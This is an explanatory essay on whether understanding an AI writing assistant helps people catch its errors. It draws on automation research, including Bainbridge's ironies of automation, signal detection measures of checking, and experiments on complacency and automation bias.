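# Does knowing how an AI writing tool works make people better at catching its errors?

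## What does it mean to oversee an automated system, and to understand one?

An AI writing assistant uses a language model to suggest, draft or rewrite text, which a person may accept, edit or reject. Someone writing a job application with such an assistant presses the Tab key, sees five suggested sentences and inserts one of them. In the few seconds this choice takes, the writer is also overseeing an automated system, and often nobody else will check the sentence before the employer reads it.

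For four decades, researchers have studied how pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators supervise automated systems. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating a job can leave the remaining human with a harder one. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested the common assumption that writers who understand how an AI assistant works will supervise it better. Those who had learned how their assistant works produced letters with more grammatical errors. How surprising that is depends a good deal on what "understand" and "supervise" mean.

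### How an assistant produces a suggestion

In the platform that Rismani and colleagues used, pressing the Tab key sends the writer's recent text to a language model, up to a limit of 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model returns 15 candidate continuations. The software removes duplicates and blocked content, then shows the writer five of the rest, chosen at random.

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its developers have fitted its adjustable numbers to an enormous body of text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the passage, and repeats the process until the sentence is complete. Because each draw involves some chance, starting again from the same passage gives different sentences.

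Suggestions read well because grammar and tone are very regular in human writing, and a function fitted to that writing reproduces them. Facts about a particular writer can't be reliably inferred from those patterns. If a draft reads "In my last job I answered customer complaints by phone, and", a likely continuation is "reduced average response times by 30 percent", because application letters are full of such clauses. The calculation doesn't use the writer's employment history, so the claim would be true only by luck. Newer assistants can search the web or the user's own files, and developers train models further to make unfounded claims rarer, but the remaining errors are as well written as the rest of the text.

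### Oversight and knowledge, with a thermostat as the example

A home thermostat is a useful example for defining terms because its mechanism is simple. It measures the air temperature around it, switches the furnace on when that temperature falls below the setting, and switches it off when the air is warm enough.

**Oversight** means noticing when a system's output is wrong and stepping in to correct or reject it. Someone oversees a thermostat by noticing that the room is cold although the dial is set to 20 degrees, and then doing something about it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of high-risk AI in the same way, as monitoring the system's operation and output and intervening when the overseer's judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the harm it prevents, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based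 Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) similarly calls it effective when it reliably reduces the risks of using the system. Gaube and colleagues also expect an organisation to assign and train its overseers, which fits a senior radiologist auditing scans better than a person writing a letter at home. But they allow one person to be both user and overseer, as the letter writer is.

Intervening requires authority, skill and an available action. The writer has all three, because deleting a sentence takes almost no effort. Monitoring is the hard part. According to Gaube and colleagues, it requires, among other things, that the relevant cues be available and that the overseer notice them and interpret them correctly. Nothing on the page marks the invented 30 percent as an error, as a misspelling would, so the writer can catch it only by comparing the sentence with memory.

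A **mental model** is a person's internal picture of a system, used to predict and explain what the system does. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) distinguish shallow **functional models** from deep **structural models**. Someone with a functional model knows what the system does and how to use it, for example that setting a thermostat to 20 will bring the house to about 20 degrees. Someone with a structural model also knows how the system produces its output, which for the thermostat is through a loop of sensor, switch and furnace.

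People can also be wrong about how a machine works. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents about their heating and found two theories of the thermostat. In the feedback theory, the thermostat turns the furnace on and off to hold a temperature, which heating engineers consider simplified but essentially correct. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, like a tap. The furnace runs at one speed, so turning the dial far up only makes it run longer, but the valve theory implies that this warms a cold room faster. Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held the valve theory, and argued that it may still serve them well in day-to-day use. If so, using a machine successfully for years is weak evidence that a person understands how it works.

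Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguish two qualities an explanation can lack, soundness and completeness, and both terms also apply to mental models. Soundness is the extent to which each part is true of the system, and completeness is the extent to which the parts cover the whole system. The valve theory is unsound. The feedback theory is sound enough but incomplete, because a person can hold it and still know nothing about when a thermostat misbehaves.

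**Failure knowledge** is knowing when, where and how a system tends to go wrong. For example, the U.S. Department of Energy advises householders to mount a thermostat on an interior wall, away from direct sunlight, drafts, doorways and windows, to prevent "ghost readings". If afternoon sun warms the sensor, the furnace stays off while the rest of the room gets cold. A tenant who doesn't know how a thermostat works might still learn about this problem from a landlord's note about not putting a lamp under the dial. A tenant who can explain the feedback loop perfectly may never consider that a nearby lamp could cause a false reading.

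### Why people expect understanding to help

The tenant who understands the loop can work out the problem with the lamp. The device responds to the temperature where it hangs, so anything that warms that spot will keep the furnace off. Much of the hope people place in structural knowledge rests on inferences like this. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the research literature, says that a good mental model helps a user interpret and predict a system, simulate its operation mentally and understand its limits. A user who could do all of that would foresee some failures, make sense of odd behaviour and know when to step in.

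Kulesza and colleagues also argue that a purely functional model may not prepare people for surprises. Knowing how to use a computer is enough while the computer works, but it does not equip anyone to repair a machine that won't power on, because the model may lack the necessary concepts. An example in their 2013 paper complicates this a little. A novice believes that a computer remembers what one types only after one presses a "save" button. This belief includes nothing about memory or disks, yet it correctly predicts that switching the machine off too early will destroy the work. Kulesza and colleagues offer it as a case of a simple model supporting a prediction. It also suggests that depth alone does not determine how well a model predicts failures, since the novice's model includes a link between an action and a loss that a much deeper model could leave out.

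Predicting failures from the mechanism is harder for a language model than for a thermostat. A writer who learns that the assistant produces likely continuations can conclude that some suggestions will be fluent and false, and that specific claims about the writer's own past deserve a second look. This warning is useful but general. The tenant can predict trouble at a particular place on sunny afternoons, but the writer can't work out which of five sentences on the screen is the bad one just from knowing that the assistant produces likely continuations. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a proposal for a research workshop, adds that generative systems are opaque and adaptive and increasingly act on users' behalf across files, applications and the web, which may make it harder for people to form a mental model in the first place.

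The writer also has to draw the inference while writing and then act on it by checking. This takes effort, and people use writing assistants largely to save effort.

### Names for failures of checking

**Automation complacency** is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, so that its failures go unnoticed. A person who rarely checks a device that almost never fails may therefore be behaving sensibly. **Automation bias** is using an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Researchers treat the two as overlapping, and a writer who skims a suggestion and inserts it may be showing both.

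An **omission error** is a failure to act because the automation gave no alert, as when a writer leaves "form" instead of "from" because the spelling checker did not underline it. A **commission error** is following automated advice that is wrong, as when a writer lets the checker change an unusual surname into a common noun or inserts a faulty suggested sentence.

### Telling ability from willingness to reject

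Counting the errors people miss can mislead us about who checks well. Suppose two people each review the same 100 suggestions, of which 10 are wrong. Checker A rejects 8 of the wrong suggestions and 9 of the 90 good ones. Checker B rejects 5 of the wrong ones and 1 good one. A looks like the better checker because A missed two errors and B missed five, but this count leaves out the good suggestions each of them rejected.

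Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates two things that this comparison mixes together. **Sensitivity**, written d′, is how well a checker tells wrong output from right. The **criterion**, written c, is how readily the checker rejects output, whether right or wrong. One can picture each suggestion as striking the checker as more or less suspicious. Good suggestions form a bell curve around a low level of suspicion, and wrong ones form an equally wide curve around a higher level. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The checker draws a line on the scale of suspicion and rejects every suggestion above it. The criterion is the position of that line, measured from the midpoint between the centres, and a positive value means that the checker demands more evidence before rejecting.

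Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas. H is the hit rate, here the share of wrong suggestions that the checker rejects, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of good suggestions that the checker rejects. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For Checker A, H is 0.8 and F is 0.1, so d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. For Checker B, H is 0.5 and F is about 0.011, so d′ = 0 − (−2.29) = 2.29. The last row of the table shows someone who accepts everything without reading it.

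| | Wrong suggestions rejected (of 10) | Good suggestions rejected (of 90) | Correct decisions (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 8 | 9 | 89 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Checker B | 5 | 1 | 94 | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 | – | – |

B misses more errors than A because B needs far more evidence before rejecting a sentence, but B is slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. If B rejected suggestions as readily as A, including 9 good ones, B would catch eight or nine of the ten errors. With so few suggestions, a small change could reverse the gap in this ability, measured by d′. If B had rejected two good suggestions, B's d′ would be about 2.0, below A's. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how well someone checks. When only one suggestion in ten is wrong, a person who accepts everything unread makes more correct decisions than Checker A.

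Benk and Miller found this kind of hidden shift in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them with an AI aid that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But in every group that received a recommendation from the aid, people needed less evidence to say the theme was present than people working alone did. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. So knowledge of the subject, at least, can improve discrimination without changing people's willingness to say yes or no.

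A checker who catches every error may also be rejecting correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review recommendations attributed to another AI system. The reviewers rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations under every condition. But when a more elaborate account of the work accompanied the recommendations, the most susceptible reviewer went from rejecting 58% of the correct ones to rejecting 96%. Counting only missed errors would have given that reviewer a nearly perfect score. Because the reviewers were language models, these percentages are no guide to human behaviour.

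No single criterion is right for everybody. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI system. In that model, a tendency to accept the advice improves results when the system is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate. Someone writing an application letter probably knows less than the assistant about the conventions of such letters but far more about what happened in their last job, so how suspicious they should be may change from one clause to the next.

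A lesson about how an assistant works could therefore make a writer better at spotting bad suggestions, or it could only make the writer more trusting or more wary. Judging whether the lesson makes people better at catching errors requires knowing which of these changed and how many good sentences the writer now rejects. The answer also depends on whether the comparison is with a writer who learned only which keys to press, the same writer before the lesson, or someone working without an assistant. It depends, too, on what the lesson covered, since a writer can learn how a model picks likely words without learning where it tends to go wrong.

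## Why did Bainbridge argue that automation makes the human's job harder?

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, asked what remains for human operators to do once a computer controls an industrial plant. Engineers hoped that automation would reduce their problems with operators, but she argued that it could add to them. An **irony of automation**, in her sense, is a result opposite to what one would expect, such as a harder job for the remaining human. The paper, published in the control engineering journal *Automatica*, deals mostly with process industries such as chemicals and power generation, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

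Bainbridge argued that designers may see operators as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove them, but designers make errors too. She considered these errors a major source of operating problems, though she admitted that people who had collected figures on them were reluctant to publish. Designers also leave the operator with whatever tasks they can't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection.

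After automation, the operator's job is mostly oversight. The operator watches the system to see that it is working correctly and, if it isn't, takes control or calls someone more experienced. Bainbridge argues that automation removes much of what a person needs for either task.

### What taking over requires

Bainbridge says that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the feel for how large an adjustment to make and when to make it. After a long spell of watching a computer do the job, an operator who used to be good at it may be no better than a novice. For example, an operator might have to raise the temperature of a tank from 80 to 90 degrees by opening a steam valve, when the tank takes several minutes to respond. A practised operator opens the valve by about the right amount and waits. A novice opens it, sees no change, opens it further, overshoots and then closes it too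 far, so the temperature swings above and below the target. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators that found this contrast.

Lost skill also makes faults harder to diagnose. If the temperature starts swinging, an operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own last turn of the valve, and correcting their own mistakes is extra work. Operators usually have to take over because something has already gone wrong, and fixing it may require unusual actions. Bainbridge therefore argues that an operator who takes over needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

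Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the plant, which Bainbridge calls working storage. She describes it as consisting less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions that the operator has made and expects to use later. To study this kind of thinking for *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (1974), she had recorded people thinking aloud during such a task, because they made too few adjustments for their actions to show much about how they reached decisions. She acknowledged that such recordings are incomplete and may be unreliable.

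Operators need time to build a mental picture of what the process is doing. People who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must suddenly take over from a computer doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information. Bainbridge (1998), in *Processes underlying human performance*, suggests that a labour-saving change can take away thinking time in a similar way. Her example is an air traffic controller who writes the details of each flight on a strip of paper. Printing the strips would save the controller from writing them, but the controller may be using those seconds to work out how the new flight fits in with the others.

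### Why monitoring is hard

An operator who monitors an automated system may only have to call a supervisor when something goes wrong, but a supervisor who hasn't practised will also struggle to take over. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Psychologists call the decline in detecting rare signals over a period of watching the **vigilance decrement**. Bainbridge also says that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She cites no study for this, but later experimenters studied it.

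Operators usually rely on alarms to alert them to faults, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm isn't working. Another classic method is to make operators log readings so that they have to look at the instruments, but Bainbridge remarks that a person can copy down figures without taking them in.

Even an operator who could stay alert all day would have trouble judging some readings, because in some processes the correct value keeps changing. A batch of chemicals may have to follow a set sequence of temperatures over several hours, so a reading of 70 degrees that is right at noon is wrong at one o'clock. The operator needs special training or a special display to tell whether a reading is correct.

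A more serious problem, Bainbridge argues, is that monitoring the computer is an impossible task for the operator. The company installed the computer because it controls the plant better than a person does. It works faster, takes more variables into account and applies more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make these decisions, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should settle which of them to accept.

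The argument is strong for the case Bainbridge describes, in which a computer makes rapid decisions that a person could not have made as well. It is weaker when the person has time to check, or when checking an answer is easier than producing it. An operator who could not have chosen the best valve setting can still see that a tank is overflowing. She acknowledges in her conclusion that people can solve problems impressively when they aren't under time pressure.

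Bainbridge also thought the job was bad for the people doing it, because it is boring, carries a lot of responsibility, and gives them no chance to learn or maintain the skills that responsibility requires. She knew of one automated plant where operators on the night shift turned off the automatic control and ran the process by hand when no managers were there.

### Knowledge that comes from use

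Bainbridge argues that operators can devise a good new strategy for an unfamiliar fault only if they know the process well. Operators who teach themselves to run a plant choose strategies to try based on their beliefs about how it might behave. Automation interferes with this kind of knowledge by giving operators fewer chances to use it. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and operators develop this knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on how well it worked.

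Bainbridge therefore considers teaching the theory in a classroom a poor substitute for practice. Without suitable practical exercises, she writes, trainees will probably not understand much of it, because they have no framework to give it meaning. They will not remember much of it either, because they have not learned to recall it during the task. She bases this on general points about memory and cites no study that compared classroom teaching with practice. Her 1998 chapter reaches the same conclusion by observing that skilled people store knowledge in close connection with the thinking that uses it, which suggests that they learn it best while doing the task. If she is right, a plant can also lose its operators' knowledge without anyone noticing. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring many automated systems, and there was some concern that later generations would lack the skills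 these systems depended on.

Bainbridge's argument is about knowledge of the plant, such as how the pressure responds when a valve closes. This differs from knowing how the computer calculates its commands, and an operator could have either without the other. Strauch's 2017 review, which shares Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, describes the missing knowledge as knowledge of the automation's logic, which is not quite what she wrote. Elsewhere, Bainbridge does say that operators must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the result resembles a human team without a clear division of responsibility. This is a reason to give operators a structural model of the automation, but she never suggests that such a model could replace practice on the process.

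Even practice on a simulator is limited, because a simulator can reproduce only faults that somebody has foreseen, and nobody may know how the plant would behave in a foreseen fault that has never happened. Trainers therefore cannot teach operators about a system's unknown properties, but they can have them practise general strategies for solving problems with the information available, for example by simulating an improbable event that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. Written procedures are not enough, because they cannot cover every possibility and the operator has to notice and fill the gaps. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

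The 1998 chapter describes such practice more specifically. Trainees might explore a task without a set target, practise recovering from poor actions, or consider several explanations of the same events. Trainers try to minimise errors in simple tasks so that people don't learn the wrong response, but Bainbridge says errors in complex tasks can be useful because trainees learn from them about the nature and limits of the task. These exercises could give people failure knowledge through direct experience, which a lecture on the mechanism might not.

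How much training operators need depends partly on how often they have to intervene. Frequent alarms give them plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it. When intervention is rare, training has to supply that experience. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

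### Her remedies and their drawbacks

Bainbridge had doubts about many of her own suggestions. She recommends alarms, and if necessary alarms that monitor other alarms, when an operator must notice an unlikely event quickly, but she warns that a mass of flashing red lights will confuse people. A screen can show the values the process should have at each moment, but operators will not watch it if the computer rarely fails, and a computer that can generate the correct values could do the monitoring itself. Some people had proposed making failures artificially more common to keep operators alert, but Bainbridge rejected deliberate computer failures because operators would stop trusting the system. She mentions a study she knew from a conference talk, in which overall performance was worse with a computer's help. The operators still made the decisions, and checking the computer added to their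 workload.

Bainbridge also suggests changing how the computer behaves. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a pump is slowly failing, the controller may keep opening a valve to maintain the flow, and nobody sees a problem until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor unusual changes themselves. She also says that if people must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace the steps back to find where the disagreement begins. This remedy changes the machine to suit the person, which teaching people about a machine they cannot follow does not do.

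Bainbridge suggests that operators preserve their skills by taking manual control briefly in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that idea is "laughable". A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. In an emergency, she advises automatic shutdown if it is simple and cheap. If the process can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can respond. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

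She also pointed out that operators might learn little about a process from a display so clear that they don't have to think, since memory research suggested that people remember material better the more they have thought about its meaning. Similarly, an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in working out what to do.

### What later evidence supports

Bainbridge argues from earlier studies, examples and general knowledge about human skill and memory, and reports no new experiment. Strauch, a former investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, compares her predictions mainly with later accident reports, including some from investigations he took part in.

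Bainbridge warned that an operator who took over without knowing what the system was doing might set a process oscillating. The closest match is an accident on a cruise ship. The captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the ship's automated navigation system, then raised a steering limit to silence its alarms. After they left the bridge, the second mate saw the ship making turns he could not explain. He switched to manual steering, as operators learn to do in unfamiliar situations, and set off a series of growing swings. The ship heeled over by 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

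An automatic controller can hide a fault, as one did when a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a steep spiral dive. The pilots regained control seconds before it would have hit the sea. When an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, control room operators misread the alarms for more than 17 hours. The supervisors they called in also misdiagnosed the problem, and investigators found that the operators' simulator training had become routine.

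In a 2013 accident in San Francisco, a Boeing 777 approached the runway too slowly. Its pilots did not know that the automatic throttle could stop controlling the speed under certain circumstances. The airline's managers and instructors didn't know either, because Boeing had not informed its customers. A specific warning might have given the pilots the knowledge they lacked about how the automation could fail. The airline also discouraged even occasional manual flying, contrary to Bainbridge's advice.

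Accident reports show that failures like those she predicted do happen, but not how often operators take over successfully or how many accidents automation prevents. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) acknowledge in *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?* that they can't determine how widespread the problems are, because they rely on published or reported cases. The driving-simulator studies that Strauch cites compare automated and manual control directly. In one, drivers of highly automated cars took considerably longer than drivers of manual cars to brake for a vehicle that cut in, whether or not they had experience with the technology.

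Meanwhile, several highly automated industries became safer. Strauch writes that two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States in 1983, but that by the time of his review the most recent fatal jet accident there was the one in San Francisco. He attributes the improvement partly to more reliable equipment and better procedures, oversight and training. Automation can therefore make a system safer overall and still make its operator's job harder. Neither the accidents nor the simulator studies test Bainbridge's claim about classroom theory, because neither provides a comparison between people who had learned the theory and people who had learned by practice.

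### A critique of the field's remedies

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's idea to human factors, the study of how people work with machines and how to design for them. They argue that the field treats variation in how people work as a liability and tries to control it through training, procedures, design and automation. In their view, these solutions work only because people adapt when conditions differ from what planners expected. In one of their examples, anaesthesia teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before each procedure to follow rapid changes in a patient's blood pressure, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen.

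Their objection to procedures is close to Bainbridge's. They also criticise training that teaches people only what a job requires. They do not argue that operators should know less about their machines. In their account of two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training, and nobody had told those pilots about software that could push the nose down.

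Hollnagel and Dekker also identify the assumption that a machine can replace a person at one task without changing the rest of the work, which Bainbridge did not address explicitly. The assumption holds only if the parts of a system don't affect one another. Bainbridge's operators illustrate this, although she did not put it this way. While running the plant, they were also practising their skills and keeping track of its state, and when a computer took over control, they lost the chance to do either.

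Their essay is a conceptual argument and does not measure how often human adaptation prevents or causes accidents. Accidents have also fallen, which Strauch credits partly to better training and procedures. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's broad claim that the field's remedies worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

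## Why do people stop checking machines that usually work?

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on attention from Norman Mackworth, who had studied why wartime radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial and pressed a key when it occasionally made a double step. They detected fewer double steps after about half an hour. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman, who later led much of the research on automation complacency, used signal detection theory to study this kind of decline. He found that people become worse at telling signals from the background only when the task requires them to hold information in memory and events come quickly. In other tasks, they mostly become less ready to report a signal, which is known as a change of criterion.

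Mackworth's participants had one dull job. A pilot usually has several jobs at once, and has seen the automation do one of them properly many times. People miss failures in that situation too, but boredom doesn't explain those misses well.

### Missing failures while busy with something else

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple computer flight simulation. In the main one, participants had to simultaneously keep the aircraft on target with a joystick, manage its fuel, and supervise an automatic routine that monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sometimes the routine failed to correct a malfunction, and the participant had to notice and deal with it. For some people, the routine handled a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share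 alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

People whose routine had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose routine varied in reliability detected 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When the researchers removed the joystick and fuel tasks, leaving only the engine to watch, people caught nearly every failure, whether or not the reliability varied. The gauges were equally easy to read with and without the other tasks, so the competing work must have made the difference.

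The constant condition included people whose routine missed many malfunctions. In this experiment, a machine that behaved consistently may have been enough to make people check less, even when it often failed.

Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, reproduced this pattern with a computer model made of simple connected units that learns from experience. The model also reproduced the effects of task complexity and of periodically returning control to the operator. They built it to fit known results, so the fit is weak evidence that people learn in the same way. But it suggests that monitoring can get worse through ordinary learning, without an attitude such as overconfidence.

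Real equipment fails much less often than the routine in the 1993 experiment. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) therefore tested automation that failed only once in a session. About half of the participants who were doing several tasks caught the failure. This estimate is rough because each person had only one chance to detect a failure, but the situation is closer to that of a pilot who may meet a particular fault once in a career.

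The **first-failure effect** is especially poor detection of a machine's first failure after a run of correct performance. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) distinguish two kinds of first failure in a decision aid. The aid can give no advice when the user has come to expect some, which they associate with complacency, or it can give wrong advice, which they associate with automation bias.

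### Where the attention goes

The usual explanation is that people move their effort to the tasks that need it. In the 1993 simulation, participants who neglected the joystick would see the aircraft drift off target within seconds, while those who neglected the engine gauges usually saw nothing happen because the routine dealt with most malfunctions. Checking the gauges took time away from steering, and there was usually nothing to correct. After 20 minutes, someone who checked them less often would have lost very little until the routine failed.

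*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears, in experts as well as novices, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) had already listed workload among the things that affect how well people monitor automation, along with the machine's reliability and consistency. It also warned that individuals differ so much that any one person's use of an automated system is hard to predict.

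On this account, people become complacent because they are busy and have to neglect something, and the automated task looks like the safest choice. Their complacency isn't treated as a defect of character. If this is right, people should do better at their other tasks when a machine takes one over, but the evidence on that is mixed.

### Following advice that is wrong

Complacency mostly produces omission errors, but automation bias can produce commission errors too. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested for both in professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are computer screens. In simulated flights, the pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that occurred without warning. The simulation also included a false message about an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who got the message shut the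 engine down, and many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there.

The shutdown is defensible, because an airliner can fly with one engine off and a real fire may not leave time to compare instruments carefully. The false memories are harder to defend, because they suggest that the pilots didn't know how little evidence they had acted on. The sample was small, and no group of pilots flew the same events without the automation.

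In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to track a moving target with a joystick, report when they passed points on a map, and respond when gauges went into a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

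The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Skitka counted any response as noticing, even an incorrect one, so the aided students did nothing about the events they missed. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times on average, or 65% of the time, and only one student never did.

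The aid still improved overall performance. The middle row of this table comes from subtracting Skitka's figures for the events the aid handled correctly from her totals.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

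Some of the 12 were very easy without the aid. When the aid wrongly announced a red gauge, a student without it only had to do nothing to be correct. Even so, the students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses where it worked and lost about 6 where it didn't, so counting errors on the failures alone is a poor way to judge an aid.

At the rates in Skitka's experiment, an aid's harm would cancel its benefit if it failed on about one event in five. This is a crude estimate, because people would probably check more if they kept seeing failures. Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and found that people generally did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. That figure is an average over quite different tasks, and an aid that is right 95% of the time can still do harm if its few failures are serious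 and people would otherwise have caught them.

One of Skitka's results fits poorly with the idea that people simply move their attention elsewhere. Students with the aid may have stopped watching the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, but they tracked the target no better than students without it and found the experiment just as difficult.

### When checking less is reasonable

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that experiments like these do not show that anybody was complacent. A missed failure proves only that the person was not looking, or not looking properly, at that moment. Someone with several displays to watch can't look at all of them at once, and a sensible person looks less often at one that rarely needs attention. To show that a person was complacent, a researcher must work out how often an ideal observer would check and show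 that the person checked less often.

A simple calculation shows why the standard matters. Divide the time into short intervals, and suppose that a failure can be caught only in the interval in which it happens. Let p be the chance that the machine fails in any one interval, L the loss if nobody notices, and c the cost of a check in time and effort. If a check always reveals a failure, it is worth making when

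p × L > c

Suppose that a missed failure does as much harm as the effort of 500 checks. If the machine fails once in every 100 intervals, each check prevents, on average, harm equal to the effort of five checks, so checking every time is worthwhile. If it fails once in 1,000 intervals, each check prevents harm equal to only half the effort it takes. An operator who checks only when the expected benefit exceeds the effort will then never check. In an experiment, this operator would miss every failure and so have the worst possible detection rate, despite having made no mistake in deciding when to check.

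The rule can also justify constantly checking a very reliable machine if L is large enough. An airline passenger would probably not want the pilot to check the engine instruments less often to save effort. But participants in a laboratory lose almost nothing when a simulated engine fails, and they may have taken that into account.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated the ideal pattern for looking at several tasks in a flight simulation, one of them automated. In their model, the automation's reliability didn't change the ideal pattern. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, as the complacency account predicts, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this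 improvement doesn't fit complacency, which should make monitoring worse with experience.

### Measuring checks against a standard

Researchers in Berlin took up the objection by recording what people looked at. For the first of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part such as a valve or sensor failed, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. The readings needed for this were hidden. Clicking on a tank, flow meter or history graph revealed its data for ten seconds, so the computer could record every reading a student opened.

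Three groups of 14 students used an automated aid that displayed a diagnosis. In the second group, the aid also listed the actions to take, and in the third, it carried them out once the student confirmed. A fourth group of 14 worked without an aid. The researchers told the aided students that the diagnoses would be highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they must check each one before ordering a repair.

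To have a standard to compare each student with, Manzey and colleagues worked out which readings a person would need to confirm each type of fault beyond doubt. The easiest faults required two readings, others required three or four, and the hardest required two readings and two test interventions in the system.

On average, the students carried out 93.5% of the necessary checks, and this figure did not fall significantly over two hours of work with the aid. They stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than growing careless. They completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the faults that were easiest to check and 91.1% for the hardest. Students whose aid carried out the repairs were especially likely to skip the test interventions.

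After 18 correct diagnoses in the experiment, the aid displayed a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair. The share who did so did not differ significantly between the three versions of the aid. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it wasn't too difficult for people with this training.

These results answer only part of Moray and Inagaki's objection. The standard defines a complete check, but it doesn't establish whether one is worth the effort when the aid has been right 18 times in a row. Skipping a few readings might have been reasonable, though the researchers had asked the students to check every diagnosis. More importantly, checking too little did not account for most of the errors. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see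 that it was wrong.

### Looking without seeing

Those 11 students had looked at the readings, but they seem to have missed the contradiction rather than noticed it and decided to believe the aid anyway. Manzey and colleagues found that students who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings did not fit the diagnosis. Students who missed it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right.

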